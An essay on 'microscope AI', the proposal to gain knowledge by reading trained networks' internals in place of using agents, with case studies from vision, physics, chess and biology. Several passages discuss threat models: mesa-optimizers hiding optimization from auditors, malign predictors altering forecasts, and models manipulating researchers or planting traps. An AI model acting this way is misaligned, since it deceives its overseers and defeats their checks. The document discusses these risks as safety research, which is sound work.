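Optimization here means the kind of search that a mesa-optimizer performs. The plan therefore still includes an audit, but the auditors look for any such search and don't have to judge whether its goal is good. The 2019 post also allows for some automated way of acting on the insights.

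A microscope AI is useful for what people find inside it, while oracles and tool AIs are useful for their output. An oracle answers questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had described a tool as software that works out which action would score best on some measure and shows the result to a person. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Olah's example was Google Translate, which takes in a sentence and returns a translation. The microscope version would be an interface to all the knowledge of language that Google Translate contains but does not output.

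A researcher who wants to know what causes Alzheimer's disease could ask an oracle and get an answer in plain language. The answer is ready to use, but the researcher has to trust the process that chose it. If the system picks answers for their effects on the reader, the result can be terrible. In an extreme example from the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a system that has to get rid of a disease writes a report so horrifying that the patient dies by suicide, which counts as a complete success with no downside. One participant replied that a real tool would tend to choose the answer separately from choosing how to present it.

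With microscope AI, the researcher would train a model to predict who will develop Alzheimer's from genetic data, blood tests and brain scans. Instead of asking the model for an explanation, the researcher would look for features that raise the predicted risk and trace them back through the weights to the measurements. This might reveal a combination of proteins that nobody had connected with the disease. The connection would still be only a hypothesis, because the model could rely on the brand of scanner that memory clinics happen to own, just as an image network can use noodles to recognize a wok. The researcher would need an experiment to find out whether the proteins contribute to the disease.

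### Whether an ideal predictor would be safe

Hubinger judged each plan by two tests of safety, outer and inner alignment, and two tests of competitiveness. A training objective passes the outer alignment test if people would like a model that really did pursue it. Microscope AI's objective is accurate prediction. Hubinger thought it probably fails this test if "pursue" means achieving the lowest possible loss, because Christiano had argued that the universal prior is malign.

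The universal prior is a theoretical recipe for predicting anything. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and trusts short programs more than long ones. If $x$ is the data and $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ in bits, the data get the total weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,\to\, x\ldots} 2^{-|p|}$$

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with $x$. The chance that $y$ comes next is $M(xy)/M(x)$.

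Christiano worries that some short programs simulate universes, and that intelligent beings could evolve in some of those. The beings might work out that people elsewhere are using this recipe to make important decisions. They could then arrange for part of their universe to reproduce the data those people have seen. They would predict everything correctly until a decision came up that they wanted to influence, and then change the prediction.

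This works only if the beings' program gets enough weight. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it the data come from, which could take many bits. The beings can put their output somewhere easy to specify. If their program ends up 10 bits shorter than the honest one, and both match the data so far, it gets $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight. The ideal predictor would then follow the beings' program when the two programs disagree.

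Nobody can run this recipe, because it requires results from infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Hubinger said that computable approximations might be completely fine, and that whether such deception would occur in practice was very much an open question. Shah objected to the test more generally. He argued that for nearly any loss function, the behavior with the lowest loss is to tamper with the loss itself, so studying optimal behavior may teach us little about the models that training produces. The argument for deception shows that accurate prediction isn't automatically a safe objective, but it is weak evidence about any particular network.

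### Why a world model may contain optimization

Inner alignment is normally about whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. A microscope isn't supposed to pursue any objective, so Hubinger's plan is to halt if the tools detect optimization of any kind. This avoids some of the hardest problems in auditing, because nobody has to work out what objective the model has or whether that objective will still look good in an unfamiliar situation.

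The difficulty is that good predictions may require optimization. Imagine a model that predicts the moves of strong chess players. The players look for good moves, so a model that predicts them accurately needs some way of finding good moves too. More generally, if the data describe someone who chooses the best action $a$ in a situation $x$ according to a utility $u$, the model has to estimate

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,u \mid x, a\,]$$

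Hubinger thought that any world model able to answer such questions would probably run some optimization algorithm implicitly. A "pure" world model would have to exclude these questions or estimate the answers without optimizing, or someone would have to find another way to make answering them safe. Excluding them would be a serious limitation, because most data that people care about involve planning. Medical records, for example, describe the choices of doctors and patients.

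There is some evidence for the worry that a tool AI could develop its own dangerous planning. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen says this seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

One response is to leave people out of the data. Hubinger discussed this as a separate plan, STEM AI, in which a model trains only on science, engineering and mathematics, and inspectors check that it isn't modeling anything else. Such a model would be worse at deceiving people because it would have learned little about them. Hubinger also thought that a model is more likely to become an agent if it has to model agents. But nobody could use a STEM AI to learn about human behavior or to work on aligning AI with people.

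Even if there is a clear line between modeling and optimizing, the tools have to detect optimization before the model can become deceptive and hide it. Results from the auditing games give little reason to expect tools that reliable soon. Nobody has shown how to prove that a large network contains no search, although simple cases, such as telling a bottle cap from a planner, are easy.

### What it would cost and what it could do

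Training competitiveness is Hubinger's test of whether a team with a reasonable lead could carry out a plan without losing that lead. He expected microscopes to do well on the training itself. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had already shown how much a model could learn from prediction. He was less sure how much work it would take to extract the knowledge, which depends on the interpretability tools. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that most scientists can't use microscope AI because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and their own field, and few people have all three.

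Reading out knowledge is easier than auditing in that a partial understanding of the network can be enough. An auditor who understands 80 percent of a network may miss the part that matters, but the researcher studying Alzheimer's may learn something valuable from understanding 10 percent. This advantage applies only to Hubinger's second step, because checking for optimization still means covering the whole network.

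Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. Hubinger called this perhaps the biggest question mark. Better human understanding won't control a robot's fingers or help with large numbers of small decisions if hiring people to make them costs too much. He saw more promise in high-level work such as running a company or doing AI research, where a few good decisions matter a great deal and a person's time is a small part of the cost. Some customers or business partners might pay extra to deal with a human decision-maker. People could also use what they learn to safely build other systems that could do the jobs microscope AI can't.

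### Where the safety would come from

Olah believed that agents trained by reinforcement learning can cause a much wider range of accidents than models trained to predict. Readers who commented on the 2019 post proposed different explanations for why microscope AI would be safer.

Steven Byrnes, who had written about the safety of models that learn by prediction, thought the important property was that the model doesn't consider the effects of its outputs. A system that never considers them can't manipulate or deceive anyone on purpose. An agent can't have this property, because even a vacuuming robot has to predict what its motors will do. An oracle might or might not have it. Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from "myopia", his term for the property of choosing outputs by some fixed standard rather than by their consequences.

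If Byrnes is right, the safety comes from inside the model, and reading its internals is just a convenient interface that people can build separately. He hoped the interface would show how causes lead to effects, and even let people search the model's knowledge for ways to get a result they want. Hubinger said the Clarity team was working on things like this. But such a search would turn the microscope into something close to Karnofsky's tool. For example, a person who asked it how to prevent Alzheimer's would get the plan that scored best on some measure, and would have to notice any terrible side effects.

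Gurkenglas, another commenter, emphasized how the model learns, writing that "Oracles must somehow be incentivized to give useful answers, microscopes cannot help but understand." Olah said that Gurkenglas had eloquently described Olah's own reasons. But another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that training rewards a microscope for good answers too, such as the right next word in a text. In his view, microscopes differ from oracles in how people use them after training. People look inside the model instead of using its output, so the training itself still has to be safe.

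Ofer's definition raises the question of whether people could use an agent as a microscope. One reader suggested that a model would need to be an agent only during training. Afterwards, people could disconnect it from everything and study what it had learned, much as Hilton's team studied the CoinRun agent. This would make more knowledge available, since an agent can learn things that are not in any existing dataset. But it would give up the safety advantage that Olah saw in predictive models, at least until training ended.

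Gurkenglas also made a more radical proposal, to learn as much as possible from the model while giving it almost no information. He argued that even a misaligned model would be useful, because almost any goal requires an accurate picture of the world. If the model had no information about people, it couldn't design an attack aimed at them. He imagined training it on the simplest abstract game that requires general intelligence, perhaps Nomic, in which players change the rules as they go. People would then study the optimizers that formed inside it to learn about AI design. Byrnes answered that this might be safer but would make the model far less useful, because it couldn't explain Alzheimer's without information about the disease. The model might also learn much about the outside world by observing its own algorithm.

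These proposals all depend on nothing going wrong before people start studying the model. Another commenter warned that a computer training a very capable model could be dangerous even with no connections to the outside. The model might find a way to affect the world through its hardware, or it might manipulate researchers who looked at its weights. The commenter added that a model given controls might be safer in one respect, since its problems could show up while it was still small and weak.

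Byrnes half-joked about training the model under encryption on a computer buried in a bunker, then cutting the power before digging up the computer to inspect the model. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could leave manipulative traps on the hard drive. Gurkenglas suggested having another AI summarize the results from a randomly chosen angle, so that the model couldn't prepare a message for a particular reader.

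The concern about readers is reasonable for a model that plans, though such precautions would be absurd for today's models. People are part of the system as soon as they act on what they read. Branwen makes this point about navigation apps, which don't control traffic lights but can cause traffic jams because so many drivers follow their directions. A microscope gives its users more chance to understand a recommendation before they follow it, but this protects them only if they do understand it and don't just trust a summary.

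Some of the explanations are easier to check than others. An inspector can see whether a computer is connected to anything and can control which data go into training. The property that matters most for a very capable model, whether it considers the effects of its outputs, is much harder to check because the inspector would have to determine it from the model's internals.

### Why tools tend to become agents

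Even a perfectly safe microscope would do little good if everyone else built agents. Branwen argues that they will, partly because agents are worth more money. Drivers don't really want good directions, for instance. They want to arrive without having to drive. A person who has to approve every step also slows everything down. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

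$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s} \;<\; \frac{1}{h}$$

In Branwen's example, human oversight takes half of a trading system's time, so faster software can at most double the system's speed. With microscope AI, people do the reading, deciding and acting, so the human share of the time, $h$, is close to 1 and faster software gives almost no gain in speed.

People may also come to contribute little to the decisions. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

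His less familiar argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a model has to find a cutoff on a line, where every point below the cutoff is labeled "no" and every point above it "yes". To locate the cutoff to within a thousandth of the line's length, a learner that gets labels for random points needs on the order of 1,000 of them. A learner that can choose its points needs only ten, because it can pick the middle of the remaining interval each time, halving it, and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a more realistic case. It first reached a professional level by learning to predict moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that those games never contained.

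Branwen adds that an agent can always decide to take no action except giving an answer. The best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument compares the best possible systems and ignores the resources needed to train them. Branwen calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though he thinks it is the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Language models fit both parts of this view, since they learn a great deal by predicting fixed text and developers then train them further to act.

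The strength of the speed argument depends on the job. It is overwhelming for trading, but a drug takes years to test anyway, so a few months spent reading a network would matter little. The argument about intelligence is harder to answer because it applies even where nobody is in a hurry. If the cause of Alzheimer's can't be recovered from existing data, a model that can only study those data won't find it, while an agent could order the missing experiment. With microscope AI, people would do this instead. They would read the model, run an experiment and train the model again on the results. This is slower, but most science already works this way.

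### Olah's remaining hope

Olah mostly agreed with Branwen. He thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, so he ranked them last among his four reasons for interpretability and relied mainly on the other three. But he complained that people in AI safety talked a lot about avoiding a race to the bottom, yet had accepted that somebody must build agents. He argued that no law of nature requires this, and that agents look inevitable partly because many of the people who think about AGI consider them the shortest path to it. Hubinger noted one exception, Eric Drexler, who had argued in 2019 that collections of narrow AI services could do the work of a general agent.

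The 2019 post describes two ways microscopes might still be viable. Machine learning could become the field that Olah imagined, in which many researchers study existing networks anyway. Or the field could stay as it was, but with very good interpretability tools and one coalition of developers far ahead of the next. That coalition could use only microscopes for quite some time without losing its lead. It might use the time to learn how to align agents, or to gain an advantage that no rival could overcome.

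The second scenario is demanding because the leaders must have the tools, keep their lead, and accept a slower product while rivals sell agents. An advantage that nobody can overcome is also dangerous in itself. Branwen quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an oracle which works exactly as intended would give its operator immense power, and that the operator might not use it for the common good, a risk that also applies to a microscope.

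Companies have since moved away from this approach. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, notes that the leading labs are deliberately making their models more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. It also argues that developers can't simply choose to get a docile tool, since models tend to behave more like agents as they learn to solve harder problems.

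### Whether there is anything to read

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie repeated the economic objection and also doubted that people could learn much from a microscope. He pointed out that Go players study the moves of strong programs, not their weights. He didn't think anyone would learn category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, by reverse-engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao, since people already have trouble learning from textbooks written for them.

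Segerie then sorted possible discoveries by where the knowledge is. If it is already written down, people can look it up and don't need microscope AI. If it isn't in the data at all, somebody has to experiment or explore, and a system that does this is an agent. The remaining possibility is a pattern across the data that nobody has noticed. Segerie thought that a model would need extraordinary ability to find an important pattern of this kind, because even legendary mathematicians have to work on problems and don't just read. He thought a model that capable would probably be too dangerous to train, but he called this reasoning fuzzy and said he was quite uncertain.

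The last step of Segerie's objection is the weakest. A model can find a pattern because it has seen a million brain scans, even if it doesn't think better than a neurologist. Olah had already learned something about how to tell dog breeds apart from studying ordinary image classifiers, which can only label photographs. Narrow models like these are far from dangerous, and the knowledge gained from them is still worth having. The objection is stronger against the ambitious plan to replace AGI with a microscope, because that requires deep knowledge about nearly everything.

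Richard Ngo, an AI alignment and governance researcher, replied to Charbel-Raphaël that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs make possible things that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a fair answer to the claim that reading models can never work, but it isn't a reason to expect it to work in time to compete with agents.

Researchers have taught chess grandmasters new concepts extracted from AlphaZero, which also directly answers Segerie's doubt about learning from internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites this work as a reason to study models' mechanisms apart from any use in safety. But AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so these concepts came from an agent. The work supports the hope of reading new knowledge out of a network, and it is also consistent with Segerie and Branwen's view that agents are the systems that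 discover such knowledge.

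## What people have learned by reading trained models

Segerie doubts that people can learn much from a model's internals. This is partly a question of fact, and by 2026 it could be judged against several attempts to learn this way. An attempt supports microscope AI only if the knowledge came from inside the model, was new to people, and was checked against something other than the model. Knowledge drawn from a model's answers doesn't count, because people can get it without looking inside.

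### An unexpected feature

The *Distill* group was at first confused by high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond when one side of an image patch is finely detailed and the other is smooth. The neurons seemed simple and natural once the group understood them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues called them "perhaps" a small success in learning a new abstraction from a model.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and little detail on the other, each with its own preferred orientation. Researchers found them while cataloguing the network's early layers and checked their interpretation with optimized images, ImageNet photographs, and artificial patterns that had a different frequency on each side. Many of the photographs that activated the neurons showed a sharp object, such as a hummingbird's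 head, against a blurred background. But the neurons also responded to an MP3 player whose brushed metal met a shiny screen, so they detect a change in detail even where no object ends.

The weights show how this works. Most of the strongest inputs to the detectors come from two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. If $H(p)$ and $L(p)$ are the combined activations of the two groups at position $p$, each detector roughly computes

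$$z \approx \sum_p s(p)\,\big[H(p) - L(p)\big]$$

where $s(p)$ is positive on one side of the patch and negative on the other. Feathers on the positive side and blurred sky on the negative side both raise the total, while a uniform texture cancels out. The next layer uses the result mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons there that rely on these detectors most, eight help detect boundaries.

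Researchers learned this by examining the network, and it surprised them, but it was only partly new. The article points out that photographers have a word, bokeh, for the look of an out-of-focus background. Psychologists also knew that people often see the more finely detailed region as the object. The new idea was that a vision system might have neurons dedicated to this contrast in detail. Neuroscientists later found something similar in mice.

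For *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. They trained a network to predict each neuron's response, then used it to generate 20 images per neuron. The images had to differ as much as possible while still producing at least 85 percent of the neuron's highest predicted response. This resembles the *Distill* group's method of generating diverse images for one neuron, but this team could also test the images on the real neurons. When they showed the images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75 percent as strongly as they did to their single best image.

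For many neurons, the images had two parts. One could contain any piece of a certain texture, while the other had to contain a fixed pattern. In a sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77 percent preferred finer detail in the texture part. Ding's team wrote that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors, and suggested that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries.

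The resemblance is more convincing because the team set out to map which changes in an image a neuron tolerates, not to confirm the *Distill* finding. It isn't exact, because the mouse neurons need a particular pattern on one side, while the artificial ones only need a change in frequency. The tests with object boundaries used the predictive network, not live mice. The team learned about the brain from the trained model's outputs, each of which predicted the response of one mouse neuron, so nobody had to interpret the hidden layers.

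### Formulas from a physics network

Three months after *Zoom In*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, reported a stronger case. They used a network whose structure made it easy to read. It predicts how each particle in a simulation accelerates. For every pair of particles, a small network $\phi^e$ produces a list of numbers called a message. The program adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network $\phi^v$ turns the sum into an acceleration:

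$$\hat a_i = \phi^v\Big(x_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} \phi^e(x_i, x_j)\Big)$$

Newton's mechanics has the same form, since the forces on an object add up and the total determines its acceleration. But nothing in the training required the network's messages to be forces, and each message had room for 100 numbers. The team therefore added a penalty that pushed the network to use as few of them as possible. In a two-dimensional simulation of particles connected by springs, the two numbers that varied most then matched the true forces almost perfectly. Their $R^2$, the share of their variation that the forces explain, was 1.000, compared with 0.032 without the penalty.

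The next step was symbolic regression, in which a program tries out algebraic expressions and keeps those that are both simple and accurate. For one component of the spring messages it found

$$\phi^e_1 \approx 0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y - \frac{0.60\,\Delta x + 1.37\,\Delta y}{r} - 0.0025$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between two particles along each axis and $r$ is the total distance. This is very nearly $(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)(1 - 1/r)$, which is zero when $r = 1$ and otherwise proportional to how far the spring is stretched or squeezed. It is the law the simulation used, seen along a tilted axis.

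Training a network first makes the search much easier. If a law has two unknown parts, with a billion candidate expressions for each, searching for both at once means considering $10^{18}$ combinations. Once a network has learned the parts separately, the program can fit them one at a time and consider only two billion candidates. But the method doesn't always work. For charged particles in two dimensions, the messages of the penalized network had an $R^2$ of only 0.004, although limiting the messages to two numbers from the start raised it to 0.947.

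These laws were already known, so they only tested the method. The team then tried a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how dense the matter around a halo is from the halos nearby. Cranmer's team trained a network on a simulation with 215,854 halos and extracted this formula for the excess density $\delta_i$:

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

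Here $M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos, and the $C$s are constants fitted to the data. The formula adds up the neighbors' masses and gives less weight to distant ones. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that added up the masses within a fixed distance. Some of the improvement may come from flexibility, since the new formula has seven adjustable constants and the old one has three.

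A second test makes that explanation less likely. The team withheld the densest 20 percent of the halos, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula of the same form.

| | Average error on halos used in training | Average error on the hidden, denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was better on the kind of halo it was trained on, but the formula was much better on unfamiliar ones. People could also read, criticize and use the formula without the network, which makes this the most encouraging result of the period for microscope AI.

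This result provides little evidence about how well people can read an ordinary network. The researchers chose their network's structure because they already knew that the interactions come in pairs and add up, and InceptionV1 has no such convenient parts. They also checked the result against a simulation rather than the real sky, and they left the formula's more puzzling features for a later study.

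### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses these outputs to explore continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether the network had nevertheless developed concepts that chess players would recognize.

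They took concepts that people had already turned into code, such as king safety or whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept and each layer $d$ of the network, they trained a linear probe to calculate the concept from the activations $z_d$:

$$g(z_d) = w \cdot z_d + b$$

The probes were trained on up to 100,000 positions per concept, taken from human games. If a probe works on new positions, the layer it reads contains the information in an accessible form. Many concepts passed this test, and the network's relative piece values approached those in chess books.

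A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined, so probing AlphaZero taught people about the network rather than about chess. A probe's result is also only a correlation, which doesn't establish that the network uses the concept. The researchers tried to find concepts without labels by splitting the activations into recurring patterns, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, where any unfamiliar ideas would probably be.

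One finding bears on Hubinger's requirement that a microscope perform no optimization. The team trained a probe to reproduce the score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gives a position. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe was too favorable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The network had apparently taken the coming capture into account, which suggests that it looks at least slightly ahead even without the search program. The researchers found this evidence in a few odd errors, and they already knew the network was part of a planning system. Proving that a network contains no planning would be much harder.

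McGrath's team also compared four training runs of AlphaZero on the Ruy Lopez opening. Two of the networks assigned 86 and 89 percent of the probability to one reply for Black, and the other two assigned 89 and 93 percent to a different reply. Many experts consider the two moves equally good, so someone who had studied only one of these networks could easily have mistaken the result of a single training run for a fact about chess.

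### Teaching grandmasters

The paper ends by asking whether people could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. Several of the same researchers took up that question in the study that Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) published as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for ideas that could explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the line that AlphaZero prefers, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point in a line it rejects. The team searched for a direction $v$ that is at least as strong along the preferred line at every step:

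$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \,\ge\, v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t$$

Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, sets most entries to zero and so keeps the concept simple. The team used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version had probably learned something relevant to them late in training.

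To find the useful candidates, the researchers trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it played better in new positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that could be described better with activations from AlphaZero's own games than with activations from human games. It removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

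Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles before trying new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
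| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, provoking Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice seemed new. The grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles on this concept before studying and 2 of 4 afterwards.

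An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes a failure involving the concept of taking space on the board instead of winning back material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round, but in the second round rejected the right pawn advance because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. In their comments on the later puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another.

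Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which is fair given that it involved four grandmasters and about 100 answers. The grandmasters may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had simply learned to look for strange moves. The artificial student improved much less when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The experiment included no such comparison for the grandmasters, so nobody knows how much they would have gained from studying AlphaZero's analysis of any difficult position.

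The study also combines reading internals with learning from outputs. The researchers used the activations to find the concepts and choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves. They never received a name or an explanation for any concept, and the researchers could offer only rough ones, describing one concept as dynamic piece maneuvers across the whole board. Analysts had already learned from AlphaZero's published games, without looking inside it, that it tends to advance the pawns at the edges of the board. Segerie's point that players study a program's moves and not its weights therefore partly holds. Reading the internals added a way to pick out moves that share an idea people don't yet have.

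This fits Olah's hope that people could, with effort, learn a superhuman program's abstractions. Someone using microscope AI for safety would want more, though, because people who can apply an idea but can't state it have trouble judging when to trust it.

### Genes and blood tests

Biology is a better test of the original idea, since models there learn from data that people can't read for themselves. Geneformer and scGPT, for example, learned from records of which genes are active in individual cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted more than 107,000 features from the two models. Between 29 and 59 percent of the features matched entries in databases of known biology. The matches suggest that the features mean something, but they only recover what biologists already knew. The remaining features could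 be undiscovered biology or artifacts of the method, and researchers can't tell which from the databases.

Biologists especially want to know which genes control which others, but Kendiukhov found very little of this knowledge in the models' features. Even in a control that used several tissues, the features reflected it for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes on and off. In a second paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov removed features from the models and measured how later features changed. He compared the results with laboratory experiments that turn down individual genes, and the direction of the effect was right 56.4 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. The paper concludes that the models encode which genes are active together, not which genes cause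 others to change.

This is the same problem as with the noodles and the wok. Removing a feature shows what causes what inside the model, but the model may have learned only correlations, in which case even a perfect microscope would reveal only correlations. Work on models of DNA sequences is at an even earlier stage. *Genome-Factory* (2025) describes software that extracts features from such models and links them to measurements, and presents this as an initial step rather than a fully validated tool for discovery.

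The real case closest to the earlier Alzheimer's example involves Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that looks for signs of the disease in DNA fragments circulating in the blood. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported evidence that the model uses the lengths of the fragments, which Goodfire describes as a new class of marker for detecting Alzheimer's. To test the idea, the researchers trained a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.78, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

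Like Cranmer's formula, the simple model lets people use and test what they found without running the original, but it loses some information. The trade publication GEN reports that the full Pleiades model detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89 percent success, or 97 percent when combined with protein markers, although these figures measure something different from the 0.78.

The fragment-length result comes from a pilot study, and Goodfire says the project's difficulties include small datasets, confounding factors and doubt about which signals would hold for new patients. If the samples from patients and healthy people differed in some way unrelated to the disease, the simple model could pick up the same false signal as the large one. A test on patients from other clinics would help rule this out. The result could improve diagnosis, but even a reliable marker may not show what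 causes the disease, which is what researchers would most like to know.

### Compared with what agents deliver

AI agents have begun to deliver major discoveries as finished answers. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In 88 hours, about 10,000 AI agents found a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

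People learned this result without reading the model's activations. Microscope AI has little to offer in a field like this, because the output already contains the reasoning, and people can verify it without trusting the system that produced it. The speed is also hard to match.

People have a better chance of learning something from a model's internals when its output is only a prediction. An Alzheimer's risk score doesn't show the role of fragment lengths, and a predicted density doesn't include a formula, so someone has to look inside the model to find the explanation.

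But reading a model usually teaches people only part of what it can do. After their lessons, the grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half the puzzles, and anyone who only wants the best move will run AlphaZero. AI may also take over the reading. AI models have already decoded small networks from their weights, and an agent could use the same tools to study a model like Pleiades, propose a marker and order the experiment to test it. Microscopes would then become tools for agents, which could be very good for science but would remove the safety reason for preferring microscopes to agents.

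None of these projects aimed to make AI safer by using a microscope in place of an agent. Cranmer's team wanted to find physical laws, and Schut's team wanted to teach people what a game-playing agent had learned. Goodfire says the uses of its work on Pleiades include choosing which hypotheses to test in the laboratory and helping Prima Mente improve the model's design.
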